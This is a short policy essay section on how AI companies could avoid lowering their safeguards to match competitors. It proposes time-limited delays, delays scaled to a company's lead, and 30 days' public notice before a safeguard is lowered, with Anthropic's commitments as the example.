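### Alternatives to matching a competitor downward

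Companies could make *time-limited commitments* that hold regardless of what others do. A company knows in advance the most it can lose by making such a promise, and observers can easily check whether it kept to the dates. Anthropic's 14-day wait works this way, though the company calls it an experiment and could end it. A short promise may expire before anyone has fixed the problem, so the company should state what it will do with the time and what would make it extend the delay. Anthropic has said it will delay training beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

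A company could also tie its *delay to the size of its lead*. For example, it might promise to spend up to half its lead on extra safety work, which would be up to six weeks for a three-month lead and two weeks for a one-month lead. Anthropic's existing promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant, whereas a sliding scale would keep some delay in place. The company would have a reason to understate its lead, so an outside evaluator should measure it. Companies without a lead would need another kind of promise, such as one with a minimum-participation clause, which takes effect once enough competitors join.

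*Public notice* would make it harder for a company to lower a safeguard on weak evidence. Anthropic can publish changes to its policy as late as the day they take effect, while a state leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty must give three months' notice. A company could promise to give 30 days' notice before lowering a safeguard, name the competitor it was responding to, and publish its evidence, except for details that would help an attacker. Testers would have time to check the claim, and the competitor could dispute it or remove the reason for the change by strengthening its own safeguards.
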